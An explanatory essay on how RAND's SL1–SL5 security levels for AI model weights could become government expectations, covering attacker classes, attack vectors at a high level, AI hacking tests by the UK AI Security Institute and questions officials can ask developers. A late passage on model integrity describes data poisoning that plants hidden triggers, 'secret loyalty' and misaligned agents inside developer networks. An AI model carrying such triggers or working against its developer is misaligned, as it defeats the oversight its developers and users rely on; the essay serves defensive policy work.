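# How technical security levels become government expectations and compliance rules for private AI developers

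## AI model weights and the five security levels

The five security levels for AI models, SL1 to SL5, describe how well a company protects a model against theft. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set them out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, from amateurs with a few days to spare up to the most capable intelligence services. A system meets a level if it would probably stop attackers of that class from copying the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, cite such levels in voluntary safety policies. Government officials can use them to ask those companies precise questions, and lawmakers can draw on them for binding rules. But RAND wrote the levels as guidance for security teams and a common vocabulary for policymakers, and turning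 such guidance into a rule that an auditor could test a company against takes a good deal of work.

### What a thief gains from the weights

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program sets the model's architecture, meaning the kind and order of the calculations that turn input text into output. Training on huge collections of text gradually adjusts the weights until the calculations yield useful answers, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. In 2024, a frontier model's weights already filled terabytes of storage.

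Producing a model's weights costs far more than copying them. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival trying to reproduce either model would also need its training data and the engineering knowledge behind it. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, the step in which a finished model produces text. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), according to a 2024 estimate. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know. A thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the stolen weights.

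Stolen know-how is less useful to most thieves than stolen model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for RAND on protecting research ideas, points out that a secret training method helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, whereas a weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability".

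While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of this constrains a person who runs a private copy, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Nevo and colleagues count one known case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

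A company has a commercial reason to protect its model weights because it would lose an investment if they were stolen, but other people may lose more. If a model could help its user attack computer networks or misuse biotechnology, the victims of a theft would mostly be strangers to the company. A firm that spends on security only up to the value of what it stands to lose itself will then spend too little from the public's point of view. Nevo and colleagues add that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its own organisation. The potential harm to outsiders is the main argument for giving them a say in how a private company guards its servers. This argument applies only to models that somebody has reason to keep secret. Securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer publishes them, and RAND took no position on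 which models deserve protection.

Another reason RAND concentrated on weights is that they are easier to defend than the developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and transferring that much data takes time and leaves traces. If a device lets data out at no more than one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. Most employees also never need to read the weights, only the model's answers, which a company can provide through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. However, customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour, so the company cannot simply keep the weights on computers with no network connection.

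### Attackers, attacks and odds

Many cybersecurity frameworks existed before 2024, but general ones, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own targets. Nevo and colleagues find this reasonable when a breach mainly hurts the organisation itself, but object that when it hurts society, companies setting their own targets can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. They instead specify the attacker first, then work out the defences needed.

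The RAND report draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats, meaning employees who steal or who help thieves. Because more than half the experts had worked at frontier AI companies, RAND heard from people who knew the systems, and probably also adopted some of the industry's sense of what is practical.

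RAND worked with these experts to sort attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The figures for each class are rough upper bounds, so a class includes operations less capable than the one described or comparable to it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure, no access |
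| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources |
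| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion | state-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

Attackers' budgets grow only tenfold between OC3 and OC4. The larger change is in resources that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Insiders are hard to classify because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a criminal gang but starts with inside access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part.

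The next step was a list of attack vectors, that is, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues arrived at 38, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- abusing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as tricking a model into executing code
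- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical entry
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants

The researchers included an attack vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public. Many of the 38 vectors are separate routes to the weights, so strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another. A company with excellent software defences could still have its weights stolen from an unguarded data centre.

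RAND then estimated how likely each attack vector is to work for each attacker class, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. Each estimate is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. If a class includes different kinds of attackers, as OC3 does, the score reflects whichever is best at that attack.

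A score of 1 therefore still leaves attackers a meaningful chance of success. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of success and ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Nevo and colleagues warn of this effect, which matters most for targets that many groups want.

The scores are expert opinions gathered through a structured process. The researchers showed the experts draft estimates, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and each published number is a rounded central value of the views RAND received. The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states, and they disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical emissions or timing. Secrecy makes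 firm evidence about state attacks scarce. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### From scores to levels

The five security levels correspond to the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, and the scores largely determine the level at which each defence belongs. A measure against a given attack enters at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that attack. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, so scores never fall from one class to the next.

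Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. OC3 is the first to score above 1, so SL3 introduces a programme against insider threats. Side-channel attacks score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so defences against them start at SL4, with protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on electronic emissions. SL5 adds stronger defences, such as deliberate noise and time delays. Social engineering, which means manipulating employees into giving access away, already scores 3 for amateurs (OC1), so the defence starts at SL1 with multifactor authentication, a login that requires more than a password. Slightly more advanced tricks defeat the common forms of it, so SL2 calls for hardware security keys where staff handle sensitive material. The first score above 1 determines the level where a defence begins, and later levels often require a better version.

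The rule also ignores some differences between attacks. Bribery crosses the line by rising from 1 to 4 and side channels by rising from 1 to 2, but the rule treats both as attacks to stop at that level. Besides applying the rule, Nevo and colleagues considered how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs, and they revised the lists in repeated consultation with the experts.

The scores have one consequence that a company could easily miss. Eight attack vectors, by RAND's count, are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. (Nine rows of the published score table fit that description; the total comes to eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 for OC5 alone.) The eight are:

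- backdoors that someone plants on purpose in security products or protocols
- model extraction, which reconstructs the weights from the model's outputs
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-in
- placing an agent as a job candidate
- putting pressure on the organisation as a whole

A firm can follow good commercial practice for years without encountering any of these attacks, because the criminals it normally worries about cannot carry them out. Its record of keeping criminals away is therefore little evidence of how it would fare against an intelligence service. Several SL4 measures, including integrity tests for employees and the vetting of investors, make sense only in light of this threat.

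All the scores describe feasibility in 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors, including social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI, as liable to change very rapidly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national effort on AI security, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. That would change the lists of defences. When a weaker class's score on an attack rises from 1 to 2, the rule moves the first defence against that attack down to that class's level, and a company that has completed the old list no longer meets the level in full.

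### The five levels

Nevo and colleagues define each level by the attackers that a system should withstand. For each level they also give a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures and policies that they estimate to be the minimum for withstanding those attackers. The table gives the definitions, largely in RAND's words, with a few typical measures and the number of independent security layers that the benchmark requires.

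| Level | A system that … | Typical measures in the benchmark | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1)" | multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive assets; basic security training | none specified |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" by attackers using moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks (OC2) | weights only on servers, never on local devices; hardware keys for sensitive interactions; mandatory external reviews | none specified |
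| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3)" | access to weights only through an interface that hinders copying; an insider threat programme; simulated attacks by an elite outside team | 2 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4)" | isolated weight storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects weights while the machine is using them | 4 |
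| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations to which the most capable institutions give top priority (OC5) | weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also implemented everything at SL1 and SL2. The benchmarks at every level draw on existing government security standards. RAND wrote the benchmarks for five settings: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises.

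The definitions are carefully qualified, and a contract or law that borrows them takes on the same qualifications. None of the levels guarantees that an attack will fail. The definitions of SL1 to SL4 use the word "likely", and those of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" of the operations in their class. SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that a developer could plausibly claim this protection. Because each level's definition and benchmark share a name, "we are at SL3" can mean either that attacks by syndicates and insiders would probably fail or that the company has installed the listed measures. Experts disagree about how far installing the measures shows that attacks would probably fail, particularly at SL4 and SL5.

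SL1 is sensible use of modern commercial products and cloud services, and stops little beyond the most trivial attackers. SL2 mainly means applying standard security measures everywhere. It leaves out insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 assumes that the attacker already has unexpected access, whether as an employee or through a zero-day (a software flaw not yet known to the vendor), so the defender has to reduce the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. At SL4 the defender stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points and builds the protection into specialised hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. SL5 keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world.

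The independent layers follow from the same assumption about zero-days. An attacker with fifty zero-days, rather than two, can defeat many defences, including the monitoring software that should raise the alarm. Further layers help because the attacker must get through all of them. If, for illustration, a strong attacker has an even chance of breaking any one layer, they will get through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in sixteen, and eight layers one time in 256. This holds only if the layers are independent. Eight barriers that all trust the same administrator's account are in effect a single barrier, so anyone checking this requirement has to look for shared weak points as well as count the layers.

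Much of the middle of the scale was achievable when RAND published it. RAND's urgent recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and starting insider threat programmes. Nevo and colleagues judged most of the recommendations feasible within about a year and noted that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented them.

### The top level and the status of the benchmarks

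Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect a model that customers can reach over the internet from the most capable states, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. They recommended developing a device for AI models like the hardware security modules that banks and others use to perform calculations with cryptographic keys without ever releasing the keys. They thought the critical measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. They doubted that companies would start unprompted, and they expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to put them all in place.

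The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security circles, has begun some of that work by drafting a technical roadmap and a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first revision appeared in May 2026, concentrates on requirements that a developer must plan years in advance, such as buildings and hardware procurement. According to the summary carried by MATS, a research fellowship programme, keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now", because nobody can retrofit such capabilities at short notice. Two years after RAND's judgement, the task force still treated SL5 as a goal for the end of the decade. A government that required it of a developer today would be requiring something that no one has shown how to build.

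The lower levels face a different obstacle, since RAND did not intend any of the lists as rules. Nevo and colleagues write that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. They add that the levels do not by themselves imply how much security anyone ought to have. RAND repeated the caveat in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the approach to research ideas. They also renamed the original scale "weight security levels", WSL1 to WSL5, to separate it from a new scale for ideas. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other, so an official who asks a developer for its security level now has to specify whether the question concerns weights or ideas.

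The reservation is sensible advice between security professionals. A fixed list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses, and a good team may protect the weights just as well by other means. But the reservation also makes it harder to hold a company to a level. The SL3 benchmark, for example, calls for "effective honeypots", decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves. A security team can use its judgement about what counts as effective, but an auditor would need a definition, and before that a government would have to decide which models need SL3.

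## What it means to meet a security level

A developer that announces "we are at SL3" may be making any of three claims:

- an outcome claim: the system would probably stop OC3 attackers, meaning criminal syndicates and insiders
- a measures claim: the company has installed everything in RAND's SL3 benchmark
- an equivalence claim: the company has replaced some listed measures with others that serve the same purpose

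RAND's 2024 report gives each security level a definition and a benchmark, and a developer could claim to meet either one. The report also leaves room for a third claim, since its researchers accepted that a company might be "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way". At least one frontier developer has said which claim it is making. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, quotes a policy whose levels follow RAND's security goals and principles but not its listed measures. A missing measure therefore wouldn't disprove that developer's claim. The policy also promises only security "generally aligned" with RAND's level, a qualifier that the reviewers call vague.

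### How the claims come apart

A company can install every listed measure and still have weights that are fairly easy to steal, partly because the benchmark leaves many settings open. One option at SL3 lets researchers run their own code on the weights, provided that the machine releases data slowly. RAND's example is a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is well under 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. In the same passage, RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because heavily compressed copies still work well. The intruder would then need about two months, and an OC3 operation has several. Monitoring, which SL3 also requires,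 might well catch the theft. Still, a company could cite either setting as proof that it has the measure, although the quota could let out more than a hundred times as much data as the hourly cap.

A company can also lack some of the measures a security level calls for and still be as secure as one that has them all. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company with 2,000 employees needs 100. A company of that size with 70 excellent specialists would fall short, though it may be as hard to steal from as one with 100 ordinary specialists. The benchmark also includes decoy systems, even though RAND notes that many experts think they are ineffective.

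Even if each substitute is as good as the measure it replaces, together they may not achieve the intended security outcome, because they may share a weak point. For example, they may all depend on one administrator's account.

Claims about measures are easier to verify than claims about outcomes, because an outsider can inspect measures, while an outcome claim is a forecast about attacks that have mostly not happened. RAND estimated each benchmark as a minimum, so having every measure in place does not prove a system is safe, though a missing one is a reason to ask questions. The closest test of an outcome claim is a simulated attack. The SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with access to the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. Reviewers test each independent security layer separately and count the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole. A company can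 plausibly hire a team that resembles an OC3 attacker, but no company can hire a realistic imitation of an OC5 attacker, so outcome claims are harder to test where the stakes are highest.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer has installed every SL3 measure, but an old experiment left a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The outcome claim is false, since a thief can take the easier copy. The measures claim may also be false, depending on how one reads it. The benchmarks apply to every copy, and from SL2 upwards a developer must either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. If the developer searched regularly but missed the server, it followed the procedure but left a copy poorly protected. An auditor who checked only the search records would pass it.

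A developer with superb defences against hackers but few safeguards against its own staff might stop a criminal syndicate and still lose the weights to a disgruntled researcher. OC3 includes both threats, and the SL3 benchmark combines the measures against each, so this company can't fully claim either to withstand OC3 attackers or to have the SL3 measures in place. It could claim to withstand outside attackers of OC3 strength, but even that is less certain than it looks, because hackers often take over an employee's account, and an intruder with a researcher's login can do whatever the researcher can. If 600 engineers can read the weights, an outside attacker has 600 accounts to target. RAND therefore caps access at SL3: at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a rate-limited interface, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.

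A developer may train a model at SL3 while a partner hosts it for customers at SL2. RAND considered training and hosting by another organisation as separate environments, so the developer can truthfully say "our training environment is at SL3". But the partner holds the same weights, and a thief could steal them there instead, so the model is only as secure as its weakest host. The SL3 benchmark also requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to match the developer's own security. If the partner hosts last year's model while the developer trains a new one, the new weights can be at SL3 while the old ones are at SL2. A level therefore applies to a particular set of weights and every place that holds them, including places with compressed versions, and a company with several models may have several levels.

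A developer that publishes its weights has not failed to meet a security level, because there is nothing left to steal. It may still need strong security before the release date, or for models that it keeps private. RAND's position is that developers should consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it when they decide whether to publish. The answer depends on the model's abilities, not on a security level.

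### How far the experts agreed

The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over the details of SL3. Some wanted the whole level slightly stricter, some wanted it slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, which would make SL4's additional restrictions expensive and unnecessary. Others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case no developer could truthfully make the outcome claim for SL5, whatever it installed. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between these positions.

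The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a few dozen people at most have access, while others called such a drastic reduction unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on how fast data can leave a system. Some considered these limits a very useful defence that would barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which of them matter most. This is important when judging a company that has 90 percent of the measures, because the missing tenth may be trivial or decisive.

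There was overwhelming agreement that modern, well-run basic infrastructure is important and that confidential computing is promising. Without such infrastructure, a security team cannot see or control what happens on its own network. Confidential computing was not ready for full-scale use on AI hardware in mid-2024.

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting research ideas and found a similar pattern. The experts again agreed about the lowest levels. They split, partly by career background, over physical precautions such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. People from the intelligence world mostly thought these measures essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Few disputed that strong security is expensive or that it is needed against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether a given organisation's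 secrets justify the expense, a value judgement that more technical evidence would not resolve.

Later work has not removed the uncertainty about SL5, the highest level. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 needs many controls beyond those in their draft standard, including most of those in existing high-security standards. A developer that fully followed the draft therefore could not yet make even the measures claim.

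### Why a level drifts

RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do in 2024. As attackers improve, a company's claim that it can withstand a given class can become false even if the company changes nothing. The best public measurements of this improvement come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI gives models hacking tasks and rates each task by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because the suite has only six tasks of eight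 hours or more, but leaving out any single earlier model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. On a set of expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI.

Such exercises test one skill at a time. Stealing weights would require an attacker to combine many steps, and AISI tests whether models can do this on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with separate corporate, management and research sections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in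 five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title took control of the research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows for OC1, its weakest class of attacker, which covers amateurs. However, RAND assumed that attackers with so little time and money would also have little skill.

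The test does not show that an amateur can now defeat SL3. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network or responding to alarms, whereas SL2 calls for a qualified team on call at all hours and SL3 adds continuous monitoring. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, while SL3 gives production systems only seven days to install critical ones. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The network did have single sign-on,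 a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The test suggests that these preventive measures alone now delay attackers for less time, and that a company depends more on the people who notice an intrusion and stop it.

Safeguards offer only temporary reassurance. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, amateurs will have access to today's AI hacking abilities without safeguards in well under a year. Some unskilled criminals already make money from ransomware written by AI, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of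 an industry body for AI safety.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and help repair them before an attacker arrives. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, argues that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale but has not created new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. If he is right, RAND's list of 38 attack vectors may remain largely valid while its feasibility scores go out of date. The scores for software attacks are the most likely to do so, because an AI model that finds software flaws is much less help to somebody planning an armed break-in.

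Deadlines for software updates show how a fixed list of security measures becomes outdated. For critical updates, RAND's SL3 benchmark allows two days on employees' devices and seven on production systems. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws in their internet-connected systems within hours. A company that takes the full time allowed by the 2024 benchmark is therefore slower than the British government now advises ordinary businesses to be. It can still make the measures claim, but its outcome claim is weaker than it was. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections over time, so a claim to meet SL3 means little without the date of the benchmark used.

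### What the weight levels leave out

Even a perfect SL5 system would protect only against theft of the model's weights. The security levels do not cover misuse, such as a customer persuading a model to help with a crime. RAND also excluded attacks that knock a service offline and what to do after weights are stolen. Its analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, so a developer would face a significantly harder task than the benchmarks imply if its own country's intelligence services were willing to operate against domestic companies.

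RAND's separate scale for research ideas, published in July 2026, has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes but listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to ideas, such as coaxing secrets out of employees in conversation, hiring people who have recently left and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. The additions at each level therefore concern people and their habits much more than servers.

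| Level | Typical additions to the weight level of the same number |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | intrusion detection; private test versions of models |
| ISL2 | sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | formal compartments, so that each group of staff knows only its own secrets; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | encryption that separates the compartments; shielded and soundproofed rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
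| ISL5 | no remote work on protected ideas; vetting like that for government secrets; living quarters on site |

Each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. A company can therefore choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights, but it cannot reach ISL4 while its weights are at SL2.

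An attacker may also want to change a model without taking a copy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. It separates sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A future one might have a "secret loyalty" and work towards the attacker's goals in any situation, although Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this.

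The weight levels cover only part of this danger. Some SL3 measures, such as insider threat programmes and regular comparison of security software with a trusted master copy, help with both problems. But limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't stop harmful text from entering, and attackers can plant such text on public websites, where developers may collect it as training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

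Banerjee and Aarne report that no one has yet defined integrity levels to match RAND's scale, and they want NIST to write voluntary guidance as a start. They count misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a threat alongside states, insiders and terrorist groups. The existing attacker classes would need some changes, because RAND sorted attackers by people, money and time, and an AI agent already working inside a developer's network does not fit that scale well. An outcome claim about integrity would also be harder to check. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally through months of testing if nobody uses the right phrase. Integrity also matters for models with published weights, which no longer need any security level against theft, because everyone who downloads the weights depends on nobody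 having altered them.

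## Questions governments can put to developers

An official who asks a frontier developer whether its security is adequate will probably be told that it is, and learn little. The question combines a factual matter, which attackers would probably fail to steal the model, with a judgement about which attackers ought to fail, given what the model can do. The developer is best placed to answer the factual question, but the judgement also concerns the people a stolen model could harm. Security levels let an official ask which attackers would probably fail before anyone has settled which ones ought to.

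In 2024 RAND argued that developers and policymakers need a "shared language" to discuss who might attack, what a company has done about it and what result to expect. Its researchers accepted that companies should plan their own security and cannot responsibly tell outsiders everything. But they thought policymakers must be able to discuss these plans with companies, whether through regulation or voluntary commitments. To do that, both sides need to understand how much protection a given set of security measures provides.

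### Six questions

An official can replace the question about adequacy with six narrower ones:

1. Which level does the company claim, and does the claim concern the outcome or the measures installed?
2. Which model does the claim cover?
3. In which of RAND's five environments does it hold: training, research, internal use, the public service, or a partner's premises?
4. What evidence supports it?
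5. Which gaps does the company know about?
6. By what date will it reach the next level?

The third question matters partly because a developer's most capable model may not be on sale. Companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, according to *After Mythos*, a policy memo Rosen and Covino wrote shortly before the White House acted on frontier AI in June 2026. The US government's testing agreements with developers appear to cover only models intended for release. An official who asks only about the public service may therefore get an answer that doesn't cover the developer's most capable model.

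Answers to the fifth question should be interpreted with some care, because a company that lacks one measure may have found a reasonable substitute. RAND intended its benchmarks to help identify a company that "consistently falls short" of what experts expect, so a dozen gaps deserve more attention than a single gap, unless the single gap is serious.

A developer's target dates are more informative when it separates quick work from slow work. RAND generally advises finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that must move up several levels in a few years should start early on whatever takes longest, such as specialised hardware. If a developer promises SL4 in two years and has ordered none of that hardware, an official has reason to doubt the date.

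Officials might also ask about past attacks. A 2026 commentary, *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, lists incident reports about model theft among the information that government and industry should agree developers must provide. A company's record of attempted thefts can help answer the fourth question, although a clean record may only mean that the company missed a theft.

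### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Arden, with 900 employees, has just finished training a model called Arden-3. An official sends the company the six questions. The table gives two possible sets of answers.

| Question | Vague answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "Our security follows industry-leading practice and draws on RAND's framework." | "SL3, as a claim about measures, using RAND's 2024 benchmark. We do not claim to stop states." |
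| Model | "All our models benefit from strong protection." | "Arden-3. Our previous model, Arden-2, is at SL2." |
| Environment | "We protect our whole infrastructure." | "SL3 for training, research, internal use and our own public service. One partner runs Arden-3 on its premises at SL2." |
| Evidence | "Independent experts test our systems regularly." | "In September an outside team with our code and an employee's login defeated one of our two security layers. It did not reach the weights. We repaired the layer in October and have not repeated the test." |
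| Gaps | "No system is perfectly secure, and we improve ours all the time." | "130 people can run their own code on the weights, and the benchmark allows 100. We have 38 security staff and need 45." |
| Next date | "We will strengthen our security as our models become more capable." | "We will meet the access limit by the end of January. The partner will reach SL3 by June or lose its copy. We have no date for SL4, but we ordered hardware limits on outgoing data in November." |

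Even a company that has barely reached SL1 could give the vague answers. The official cannot compare them with another developer's answers or use them to check a year later whether anything has improved. The official also cannot tell whether Arden is hiding a problem or has never looked for one, so about all that is left is to ask again.

The official can act on the informative answers in several ways, and the partner is the most urgent issue. A model is only as secure as its weakest host, so Arden-3 is effectively at SL2 until June. The official can ask whether the partner could stop running the model until then, or whether the developer could serve the partner's customers itself.

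The September test also deserves a follow-up. Arden says it has the two working layers that SL3 requires, but this depends on a repair that nobody has tested, so the official can ask for a new test before accepting the claim. The two gaps in the fifth answer are less alarming. Arden gave a date for limiting access, so the official can ask in February how many people still have it. Arden gave no date for hiring seven more security specialists, and the official can ask for one.

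In its answer about states, Arden admitted that a foreign intelligence service might be able to steal its model. The government then has to judge whether that matters. This depends on the model's abilities, the threat they pose to national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere, all of which RAND lists as considerations in choosing a level. If officials conclude that the model needs SL4, they have to decide whether to offer help, demand faster progress or accept the risk for a while.

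The informative answers also make Arden look worse than the vague ones do, although both could describe the same company. If officials punish candour, developers will learn to give vague answers. Sending every developer the same questions at the same time helps, because officials can then compare a company that admits gaps with companies that have not answered, and it no longer looks like the only one with problems.

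### What governments have asked so far

The United States has come fairly close to legally requiring developers to answer such questions. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Companies had to say who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to describe how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats" and report the results of tests in which people deliberately looked for flaws in the model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out the first mandatory survey in January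 2024.

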